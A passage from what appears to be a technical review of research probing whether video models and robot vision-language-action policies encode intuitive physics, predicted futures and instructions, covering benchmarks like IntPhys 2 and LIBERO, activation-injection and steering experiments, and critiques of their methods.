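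Garrido and colleagues then varied the model's size and training. A model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85 per cent on IntPhys. Another model, trained on only 128 hours of unique video, stayed above 70 per cent on every property tested. They kept the total amount of training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this model saw its 128 hours about 2,000 times. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. Tutorial videos gave the best results, whereas short clips of hand movements left the model almost at chance. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks during training lowered the score by only about five points.

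They conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, and that the key is predicting in a learned representation. The first conclusion holds for the properties whose tests V-JEPA passed, but a later result seems to weaken the second. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a video generator that predicts the compressed codes of an autoencoder, and it scored 85.4 per cent on IntPhys. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so its codes are closer to pixels than V-JEPA's representations are.

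### Near chance on IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original IntPhys. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting and cluttered backgrounds, and every violation involves something hidden, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene has four clips. In one scene, a ball either rolls straight on or changes course, along a path with or without a brick obstacle. Rolling straight on is possible only without the obstacle, and changing course only with it. A model whose prediction error is always higher for one of these movements therefore identifies the impossible clip either with the obstacle or without it, but not both, and scores 50 per cent.

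| Accuracy (%) | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Even the best of these scores may be partly luck. On the main set, Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from about a dozen settings. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2's score corresponds to 97 correct out of 172 pairs, and random guessing would score at least that well about one time in eighteen. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so newer language models may do better.

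The original IntPhys has the same four-clip design, so V-JEPA's 98 per cent there can't come from a preference for one kind of movement. More child-like training data hasn't closed the gap on IntPhys 2 so far. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* tested a V-JEPA trained on video from children's head cameras and found limited performance on IntPhys 2, according to Xu and Cai (2026) in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*.

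### An error that follows the motion

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment separating physical validity from movement. It simulated a sphere falling towards a platform that was either solid or split by a gap. With each platform, the sphere either stopped at the platform's height or kept falling. Stopping was physically possible only on the solid platform, and falling further was possible only through the gap. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip, while the sphere was still in the air, and predicted the next three seconds. The experiment covered 256 combinations of sphere, camera and colour.

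| | Solid platform | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful outcome | Sphere stops | Sphere falls |
| Error for impossible minus lawful outcome | −0.0067 | +0.0069 |
| Lawful clips wrongly flagged (%) | 100 | 37.9 |
| Impossible clips missed (%) | 45.7 | 0.8 |

The model's average prediction error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not the platform could hold the sphere. A predictor that simply continued the fall would produce this pattern, which fits the proposal that world models extend visible motion instead of computing forces. The result also agrees with V-JEPA's weakness on solidity and collisions, and it doesn't contradict the high scores for objects that vanish.

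Hristov and colleagues fitted a single alarm threshold on 24 other configurations and used it to produce the last two rows of the table. It classified 53.9 per cent of clips correctly overall. Someone who tested the alarm only over gaps would have measured 80.7 per cent and might have trusted it.

On Physion++, a set of simulated interactions between objects, the researchers also replaced 16-frame windows with a single frame repeated 16 times. These frozen clips had a higher average error than the originals even though nothing moves in them, possibly because they are unlike most training video. Shifting the colours of a whole clip, or darkening it, lowered the error. These scores don't measure true forecasting, because the encoder processed the whole window before the program selected the context, so information from the target frames could leak into the prediction.

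Maes and colleagues found that the prediction error of LeWorldModel, which takes actions as input, rose when an object teleported. Hristov and colleagues found that it also rose when an object changed colour, although the simulated physics stayed the same. In DINO-WM, another such model, built on a pretrained image encoder, recolouring raised the error by 0.050 and a wrong action raised it by 0.003, even though the researchers had matched the two changes for their effect on the pixels. An abrupt colour change is arguably a physical violation too, since real objects rarely change colour, but LeWorldModel's error also depended on the new colour. Turning the block the agent's shade of blue gave a higher error than turning it orange in 233 of 256 episodes.

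Two claims still hold after these controls. First, LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and a third model, JEPA-WM, use the action they receive, because with the observed outcome unchanged, a wrong action raised the error in all three. Second, V-JEPA 2 encodes some information about plausibility on IntPhys 2. A linear probe classified 57.9 per cent of clips correctly, compared with 49.2 per cent for VideoMAE-v2 and 50.0 per cent for simple colour and motion statistics. With unaltered clips only, the lead over those statistics was small enough to be due to chance. Prediction error does not measure physical surprise for V-JEPA 2 on the solid platform, and the evidence is insufficient to show that it does for the other models.

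*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a conference poster, reports a similar problem with V-JEPA on transformed videos. Turning a video upside down or playing it backwards often violates physical laws, but flipping it left to right does not. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose only for the upside-down and reversed videos, as it should. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA gets its best scores, surprise rose for the left–right flips instead.

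### Surprise in the wrong place

A verdict can also be correct only because of error in an irrelevant part of the picture. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error only there. They compared this local score with the usual global one for four V-JEPA models, two trained on children's head-camera video and two on large collections of ordinary video.

For an early version of one head-camera model, the two scores disagreed on 28.7 per cent of pairs. This is less worrying than it seems, because both scores were below chance (the global score was right for 66 of 150 pairs and the local score for 71), and two sets of random guesses would disagree on about half the pairs.

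The results are more telling for videos in which an object jumps from place to place. The other head-camera model scored about 80 per cent globally but 54 per cent locally, so most of its apparent success came from outside the marked region. The larger of the older models, trained on two million videos, scored about 68 per cent globally and 73 per cent locally. Some error outside the region may be legitimate, because V-JEPA's encoder mixes information between patches, so a missing ball can alter the representation of its surroundings. All four models scored below 50 per cent on both measures when an object changed direction without cause.

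### What three training objectives leave readable

VideoMAE-v2 nearly fails the surprise test, but its activations may still hold the relevant information. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) looks for this information in models trained to predict representations (V-JEPA), restore hidden pixels (VideoMAE) or generate video from noise (LTX-Video). It uses IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), which pairs similar videos that have opposite answers. The linear probes received the average of the activations over all patches, while the attentive probes received each patch's activations separately.

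On IntPhys 2, a scene counts as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six. On MVP, a pair counts as correct only if both videos are classified correctly. The table shows results for the best layer of the largest model of each type.

| Score (%) | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
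| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

No training objective does best in every comparison. VideoMAE's lead on IntPhys 2 is uncertain, because the test set has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across training runs of the probe. LTX-Video comes last with attentive probes but is among the best with linear ones. Training the attentive probes on shuffled labels lowered their scores to between 8 and 20 per cent, so the probes weren't just exploiting the structure of the benchmark.

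The linear result for VideoMAE-v2 seems to conflict with that of Hristov and colleagues, whose linear probe was at chance on the same benchmark. Different scoring probably explains much of this. Ranking clips within a scene cancels differences between scenes, while Hristov and colleagues judged each clip by itself, which is harder. Single clips were harder for V-JEPA's surprise score for the same reason.

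A probe can sometimes read plausibility from a model's representations without relying on the order of events. On IntPhys 2, shuffling the frames before encoding left V-JEPA 2.1's scores unchanged with both linear and attentive probes. V-JEPA 2's score with the attentive probe fell by 23.5 points but remained at about 55 per cent. If an object disappears halfway through a clip, the shuffled version still has too many frames without it, so a probe could succeed by detecting an unusual mixture of frames. On MVP, shuffling lowered every score, and LTX-Video's fell by 49 points with the attentive probe.

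For LTX-Video, the researchers also tested ten levels of noise added to the video, from 0.1 to 1.0. Less noise didn't steadily make plausibility easier to read. The best linear result came at a noise level of 0.1 on IntPhys 2 and 0.8 on MVP, both halfway through the network.

### Inside video generators

A video generator starts from noise, so researchers can't simply show it a real video and record what it does. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) instead adds random noise to a real video's compressed form and runs the generator on the result. The paper found that physically possible and impossible videos were partly separable in the middle layers, even with a lot of noise, and that differences in visual quality did not fully explain the separation.

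Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, instead run the generator backwards. At each moment $t$, the network computes a velocity $v$ that moves the noisy latent state $Z_t$ towards a clean video. Reversing a step of size $h$ gives approximately

$$Z_t \approx Z_{t+h} - h\,v(Z_{t+h},\,t+h)$$

The result is inexact because the backward step uses the velocity at the end of the forward step instead of at its start. If $v$ were equal to $Z$, for example, a forward step of 0.5 from $Z = 1$ would lead to 1.5, and the backward step would return to 0.75 instead of 1. With steps of 0.1, it would return to 0.99.

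With 100 small steps, linear probes on the generator WAN-1.3B judged single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel correctly 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for a V-JEPA 2 encoder. These figures are averages over all layers, so they are lower for a network whose early layers don't encode plausibility. Probes on the compressed video that the generator receives performed at chance. The generator therefore makes plausibility linearly readable, though the compressed video must already contain the information in some form. Linear probes on the generators also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in two other generators, LTX-Video and CogVideoX.

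Plausibility was readable at nearly every noise level. This is less surprising than it seems, because the backward run ends in a specific pattern of noise from which the generator can rebuild the same video.

With only 20 steps, the generator could still rebuild the videos well, but probe accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information is specific to the exact path from noise to video. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against a strict version of this claim, because some of the signal remains after random noise takes the video off that path.

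To test for causal influence, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the generators produced videos, then scored the finished videos with their plausibility probes. In WAN, noise in the early layers lowered the scores most, although plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30. Early noise passes through every later layer and can degrade a video in many ways, so the lower scores may reflect a general loss of quality. Measuring sharpness or colour in the same videos would help rule that out.

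Steering is a more specific test. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports that probes read simulated motion and contact from activations early in denoising, far better than from the noisy input. It also reports that adding the probes' directions to the activations changed the generated video. Whether this change meets the standard for causal use depends on how it compares with the effect of adding random directions.

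Researchers can also run a version of the surprise test on generators. *LikePhys* compares how well a generator removes noise from a physically valid video and from a matched impossible one, because it should do better on videos to which it assigns a higher probability. The scores agreed well with human preferences. Denoising error is a prediction error, so it needs the same controls for colour and motion as V-JEPA's.

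A generator's own videos may still violate physics. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 396 real videos of events such as collisions and flowing liquids, which tests whether generators continue a scene correctly. Visual realism was only weakly related to physical correctness, so a realistic video is poor evidence that the generator predicted the events correctly.

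Engineers can still use the information in the activations. Tang and colleagues had CogVideoX-2B start several videos at once, used its activations to estimate how plausible each one was, and dropped the worst before they were finished. This matched the results of completing four videos and having a separate model choose the best, and it took 37 per cent less time.

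## Robot policies that encode an instruction and act on the scene

The video models discussed so far encode or forecast a scene without acting in it. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) act, but usually have no component trained to forecast the results of their actions. They might still have learned how their surroundings change, as the Sokoban agents did. A VLA can also complete a task without following the instruction, because a scene in the training data often appears with only one task.

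### Probing OpenVLA for state transitions

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for an implicit world model in OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. For each camera image, they averaged the embeddings that enter the network into one vector $e_t$. The probes received the activations $a_t$ of one of four layers, averaged in the same way, and had to predict how the image embedding would change over the next $K$ steps:

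$$f(a_t) \approx e_{t+K} - e_t$$

Predicting $e_{t+K}$ itself would have been too easy, because the image barely changes in one step and a probe could score well by copying $e_t$. The table gives the best probe's $R^2$ on held-out data.

| LIBERO tasks | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
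| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

All 123 probes with a positive score beat probes fitted to shuffled labels. In the more important control, probes given only the embeddings $e_t$ scored lower than probes given the activations in all 16 cases. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA computes the transitions itself and therefore contains a world model. They also think the world model develops during training, because probes on the activations did not reliably beat probes on the embeddings in an early version of OpenVLA.

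Beating the embeddings supports a weaker conclusion. Averaging over the whole image blurs the gripper's position, but OpenVLA's layers process the image patches separately before the averaging. A network that only located the gripper and copied its position to every patch could therefore beat the baseline without forecasting anything. Twelve of the 16 best probes also received the embeddings, so they had strictly more information than the baseline.

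The probe itself may also be learning how the arm's movements change the scene. A policy has to encode its next movement, and the arm causes most of the change in these images. If the activations encode "move left", a probe can learn what the image usually looks like after the arm moves left. Giving the baseline probe OpenVLA's chosen action as well as the embeddings would test this. A world model should also predict different results for different actions in the same state, but the probes' data included only the results of the action the robot took. The study shows that some information about the near future can be decoded from OpenVLA, but it includes no interventions to test whether the policy uses that information.

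### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, intervened in five VLAs and one policy without language. They focus on π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 movements at once, refining them from random noise in ten passes.

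The central experiment has three steps:

1. Let the robot complete task A and record the action expert's activations throughout.
2. Place the robot in scene B with the instruction for task B.
3. At every time step, overwrite the activations in the expert's last two layers with the recorded ones, at all 50 movement positions.

If the recorded activations encoded the instruction "fetch the bowl", the arm might look for a bowl in scene B. If they encoded a path, the arm should repeat the path from task A.

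To score the outcome, Grant and colleagues compared each action $a_t$ in the injected run with the actions $a_t^A$ and $a_t^B$ from ordinary runs of the two tasks. The cosine measures how closely two actions agree in direction, whatever their size:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$
$$\text{override rate} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

The condition after the bar excludes ties, meaning steps where the action resembles both tasks about equally. A tie can occur because both tasks call for the same movement or because the arm is doing something that resembles neither. Suppose 60 of 100 steps are ties and 39 of the other 40 follow task A. The override rate is then 97.5 per cent, although only 39 per cent of all steps clearly follow task A.

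| Model | Task B completed (%) | Override, ties excluded (%) | Override, ties included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 0.0 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The rule for ties greatly affects X-VLA's result but not π0.5's, which covers 1,968 episodes with almost no ties. The last column uses gripper velocity for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5. When actions are compared instead, X-VLA's rate with ties included is only 39.5 per cent. Random activations of the same size gave π0.5 an override rate of 45.5 per cent, close to chance.

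Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate of 52.1 per cent to its action expert, whose layers alternate between reading the vision-language model and processing the planned movements. But that figure averages two experiments. Injecting into the action expert gave 78.6 per cent, and injecting into the vision-language model gave 25.6 per cent. Only the action-expert result is comparable with the π0.5 result. The injection was also weaker in SmolVLA, where it replaced only part of what each layer passes on. For GR00T N1.5, the rate ranged from 85.6 per cent on one group of tasks to 33.3 per cent on another.

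### Why the replay had to work

The result for π0.5 follows largely from where the researchers injected the activations. The expert's last layer supplies everything that the output step uses to refine the noise. Once the recording replaces that layer's activations, nothing about scene B can affect the refinement. The final action is

$$a = a^A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

where $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the random noise from which the two runs started. Grant and colleagues confirmed that with the same starting noise, the injected run reproduces the recorded action exactly. A policy that located every object perfectly would behave the same way under this injection. The Sokoban channels that held the next move were almost perfectly controllable for the same reason.

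The activations don't need to contain coordinates, because each action in the simulator is a small displacement of the gripper. Replaying the same displacements from the same starting pose brings the gripper to the same place.

The override rate is also a lenient measure. It was still 87.0 per cent when the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, although a shuffled recording doesn't contain task A's path. Comparing the shapes of whole paths is a stricter test. By that measure, the injected path was closer to task A's in 86 and 91 per cent of episodes on two groups of shorter tasks, but in only 46 per cent on the long tasks.

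A partial injection is more informative because the live activations can still affect the movement. With a quarter of the weight on the recorded activations, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and completions of task B fell from 34 to 19. With equal weights, 34 of 35 followed task A. Averaging two equally strong paths should have produced more mixed results. This may be because the recording pulls the arm off course, leaving the live policy in an unfamiliar state where it corrects poorly.

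### The test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with a version of π0.5 they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. The tasks included putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm performed the task from the recording instead of the one in the instruction.

| What the researchers injected | Instruction: toy. Recording: blocks | Instruction: blocks. Recording: toy |
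|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random activations of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures, the arm first reached for the toy but couldn't grip it.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the recorded position. The paper's abstract describes the gripper releasing there, but the appendix describes it closing on empty air. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly with the colours the wrong way round.

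Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs store "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. During injection, the arm did not respond to an object in full view of its cameras, which fits this conclusion, but the injection had also stopped the camera input from affecting the output. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object, so it could locate the object visually over that distance.

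Results from policies running normally provide better evidence of stored movements. Grant and colleagues cite a robustness benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. In their own tests, π0.5 failed one task in all 25 consecutive starting layouts of one series, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. These failures are consistent with stored movements, but they could also come from a policy that aims at objects and misjudges their position in unfamiliar layouts.

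### A good reconstruction that breaks the policy

Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the VLAs' activations. They tested the SAEs by replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them while the robot worked. For some SAEs, they averaged the activations over all 50 movement positions and copied the SAE's reconstruction of that average back to every position.

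Without an SAE, π0.5 had a success rate of 89.9 per cent. The rate fell to 3.3 per cent with the averaging SAEs, although their normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05, and to 81.3 per cent with SAEs that processed each position separately.

Suppose, for example, that a layer holds +1 for the first movement and −1 for the second. The average is 0, which an SAE can reconstruct perfectly. But writing 0 to both positions erases the difference between the movements, and an error measured on the average can't reveal this loss.

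The effect of averaging depends on the model. It was about as harmful in OpenVLA-OFT, where success was 7.3 per cent with averaging and 80.1 per cent without. It made little difference in SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, and in X-VLA it helped, with success at 80.4 per cent with averaging and 50.6 per cent without. The original OpenVLA, which chooses each movement from a fixed list of values, failed every task with an SAE at any layer but the last, even though the SAEs had an $R^2$ of 0.87 to 0.96, because small errors were enough to select the wrong value. An SAE for a robot policy therefore needs to be tested by having the robot act on the reconstruction.

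A less disruptive method adds only the researcher's edit to the original activations, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In single tests on three of the models, this removed most of the damage from averaging.

### When the scene gives the task away

Running a policy with an empty instruction shows how much it can infer from the scene. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so the scene doesn't indicate which task the robot should do. In LIBERO-Object, each task has its own scene. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 12 per cent of LIBERO-Goal episodes and 96 per cent of LIBERO-Object episodes. For π0.5, the figures were 5.8 and 31.6 per cent. SmolVLA, however, failed all 500 LIBERO-Object episodes without an instruction.

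Even when π0.5 needed an instruction, it didn't always use the instruction's meaning. When Grant and colleagues told it not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes. Changing the object's name didn't significantly change where the arm ended up. Yet probes on the VLAs' late layers identified the instruction type with over 99 per cent accuracy.

Some of these tests use an empty or negated instruction, which gives the policy no other task to do. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In LIBERO-Object, for example, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" and changed nothing else. They tested two VLAs and two world action models (WAMs), FastWAM and LingBot-VA, and also tested the VLAs on a real robot in six scenes. The "went for" columns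 count committed approaches to the object or attempts to manipulate it.

| Policy | Went for new target (%) | Completed new task (%) | Went for old target (%) | Completed old task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
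| π0.5, real | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, real | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The failure resembles the maze agent's attraction to the corner, since when demonstrations always pair a scene with the same target, a policy can match them by following either the instruction or the scene. Learning to predict video didn't prevent this failure in the WAMs, however they use the predicted future.

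### Why an encoded target fails to control the arm

The instruction does affect these policies. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, success at the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from at least 98 per cent to between 49 and 87 per cent. On LIBERO-Goal, it fell to between 4 and 12 per cent. They also converted activations from intermediate layers into movements. Naming another visible object changed these movements more than naming an absent one. They used only one successful episode per model for this analysis, and they didn't test whether the movements shifted towards the newly named object.

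Linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 identified the new target almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. This was an easy test, however, because the probes read activations at the instruction's tokens, which include the target's name, so a network that only carried the word "milk" forward would pass. A better test would probe the action expert for the position of the named object, which the arm needs in order to reach for it.

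Jiang and colleagues offer three observations to explain why the encoded target has so little control. The first concerns how much the action expert receives from the instruction. Let $e_{ij}$ be the total vector that movement token $i$ receives from input token $j$ through attention, summed over all layers. The token's share is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert e_{ij}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j'}\lVert e_{ij'}\rVert_2}$$

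For π0.5, instruction tokens supplied 26 to 28 per cent of the total on LIBERO, about 10 per cent on the real robot and under 2 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The shares for GR00T N1.7 were 12 to 23 per cent.

A small share doesn't necessarily mean a small influence. Choosing between two objects takes little information, so a short vector could be enough. On RoboTwin, where the share was lowest, replacing the nouns in the instruction with random ones cut π0.5's success rate from 72.8 to 60.3 per cent, and replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut it to 48.9 per cent.

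Second, attention from the target's name can stay on the wrong object. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention remained on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up. The evidence is one illustrated example.

The third observation is that fine-tuning reorganises the instruction's activations around the scene. Jiang and colleagues split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene or only the target could account for:

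$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{target}}, \qquad U_{\text{target}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{scene}}$$

Each $R^2$ comes from a regression on the factors named in its subscript. After fine-tuning, the scene explained more of the variance in every component and the target explained less, at every analysed layer from the second onwards. A probe can still find the target because it can pick out a direction with little variation.

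The third observation is the most informative, because it compares the same network before and after the training that paired scenes with targets. The representation changed as we would expect if the policy had learned to identify the task from the scene. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that any of the three causes the failure, and they didn't edit the activations.

### Steering speed and height

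Other studies have changed what VLAs do by editing a few features. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with single neurons. Each feed-forward layer of a transformer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its fixed vector. Comparing $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron makes more likely. The researchers selected groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up", then held their activations at a constant value while the robot worked.

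In simulation, "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move about 28 per cent farther on average than "slow" neurons. On a real UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements. The "high", "fast" and random neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the program calculated the steered movements but the arm carried out the unsteered ones, so the test shows a change in the policy's output but not that a steered robot would complete the task more slowly.

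The neurons probably selected among movements the policy had already learned. Häon and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations that deliberately varied in height and speed, without mentioning either in the instructions.

### Steering the choice of object

Changing which object a robot picks up is closer to changing its goal. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports changing the object in MolmoAct2, a VLA. The study replaces the SAE's single directions with blocks of coordinates that switch on together, because quantities such as the gripper's position vary in more than one dimension.

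Each test scene had two objects at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction named one of them. Using some of the scenes, the researchers found a small set of features whose values they could edit to turn the predicted movement towards the other object. They then edited the same features in 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. The results table compares the effect of these edits with the effect of copying all the activations at the same place.

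| Place of the edit | Blocks edited | Effect recovered (%) | SAE features edited | Effect recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8 | 3.50 | 81.9 |
| Image, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6 | 36.25 | 97.3 |
| Before the action, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7 | 1.00 | 98.2 |

Each block has three coordinates, so 2.15 blocks contain about 6.5 numbers, compared with 3.5 for the SAE. The blocks are therefore less economical than the block count suggests. Ordinary SAE features recovered about as much of the effect as the blocks did at two of the three places, and more at the third. These scores cover only the first group of predicted movements, not a completed grasp.

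The same study traced features back to the training data. It used a feature active during recovery from failures to select fewer than 1.4 per cent of the fine-tuning tokens, and masking them removed the recovery behaviour.

Grant and colleagues tested steering over whole episodes. They replaced the instruction with filler words and edited the activations at those words in an early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. In LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes with filler alone and in 139 with the real instruction. They then computed the difference between the activations under the real instruction and under filler, and adding this single direction to the filler activations raised the count from 12 to 113. Adding a random direction gave 6, and adding a direction computed for another task gave 2. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not in OpenVLA-OFT.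 By the standard set out earlier, the four policies in which the edits worked causally use the encoded instruction, and in π0.5 it is nearly decisive.

### Does steering contradict the failures?

The speed and height results don't conflict with the target-replacement experiment, because a robot can move slowly while carrying the wrong object. The edits to object choice might seem to conflict with that experiment, since they show that a representation of the instruction can select the target.

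The training data probably explain most of the difference. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy can't succeed without using the instruction. Similarly, in the two-object scenes, an edit at the object's name could redirect MolmoAct2 only if it responded to the instruction. Jiang and colleagues instead chose scenes that each had a familiar target. So a policy that can turn instructions into movements can still follow the scene wherever training made the instructions redundant.

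An edit just before the action can redirect the arm whether or not the policy normally uses the instruction, as the replay experiment showed. A successful edit at the object's name is better evidence that the policy uses the instruction, because the later layers still have to find the object in the image.

None of these studies tried to steer a policy towards one object in a scene that training had linked to another object. Grant and colleagues supplied a goal only where the instruction was missing. A researcher could take a scene in which π0.5 reaches for the ketchup whatever the instruction, ask for the milk, and copy in activations from a second scene where the milk was the target in training. Repeating this layer by layer would show where the request loses its influence. As in the cheese-and-coin test for the maze agent, the arm's destination would also show whether the copied activations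 encode a goal or a place.

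## World action models: is the predicted future used?

The two world action models (WAMs) that ignored a changed instruction had both learned to predict video. A policy can learn to predict the future and still choose its actions without using the prediction. The model's design determines whether the prediction can affect its actions.

### Four designs and what each exposes

The table compares the four designs from Zhang and colleagues by what an observer can inspect and whether the action depends on it.

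| Design | What an observer can inspect | Does the action depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a video, then infer the action | The finished video | The action module receives the video, but usually the current image too |
| Generate video and action together | The video, at each stage of denoising | The action part can draw on the video or ignore it |
| Pass features from a video model to the action module | Activations, but no picture | It depends on the features, which may not contain a forecast |
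| Predict video only in training | Activations for the current image | No forecast is generated when the robot acts |

Even in the first design, the action module can learn to ignore the predicted video if the current image is enough to work out the right movement.

### Predicting the future only in training

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known example of the last design. It joins a pretrained five-billion-parameter video network to a one-billion-parameter action network. During training, the video network receives the current image and a noisy version of the future frames, and it learns to remove the noise. The action network has access to the activations for the current image but not to those for the future frames. Learning to predict video can therefore affect the actions only by changing the weights that process the current image. When the robot acts, the program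 leaves out the future frames.

The researchers compared Fast-WAM with versions that do generate a future and with one that never trained on video prediction.

| Version | LIBERO (%) | RoboTwin 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 91.8 |
| Generates video and action together | 98.5 | 90.6 |
| Generates video first | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 93.5 | 83.8 |

Fast-WAM also computes its next movements in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video prediction helps mainly by improving the network's representations during training. But success rates don't measure what those representations contain. Video training might help the policy anticipate what happens next, or only make objects easier to locate.

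### What the deeper layers contain

In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Fast-WAM with a copy trained on actions alone. They used linear probes to predict, from each model's activations for the current image, how the compressed image would change. The probes did better on Fast-WAM, and the margin grew with depth, so video training makes the future easier to decode from the deeper layers.

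The team then used gradients to find the eight directions in each layer along which small changes affect the action loss most. They trained new probes to predict the main component of the future change from those directions alone. The table compares the $R^2$ of these probes with that of probes using eight random directions.

| Layer | All activations | Random directions | Action directions |
|---|---|---|---|
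| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
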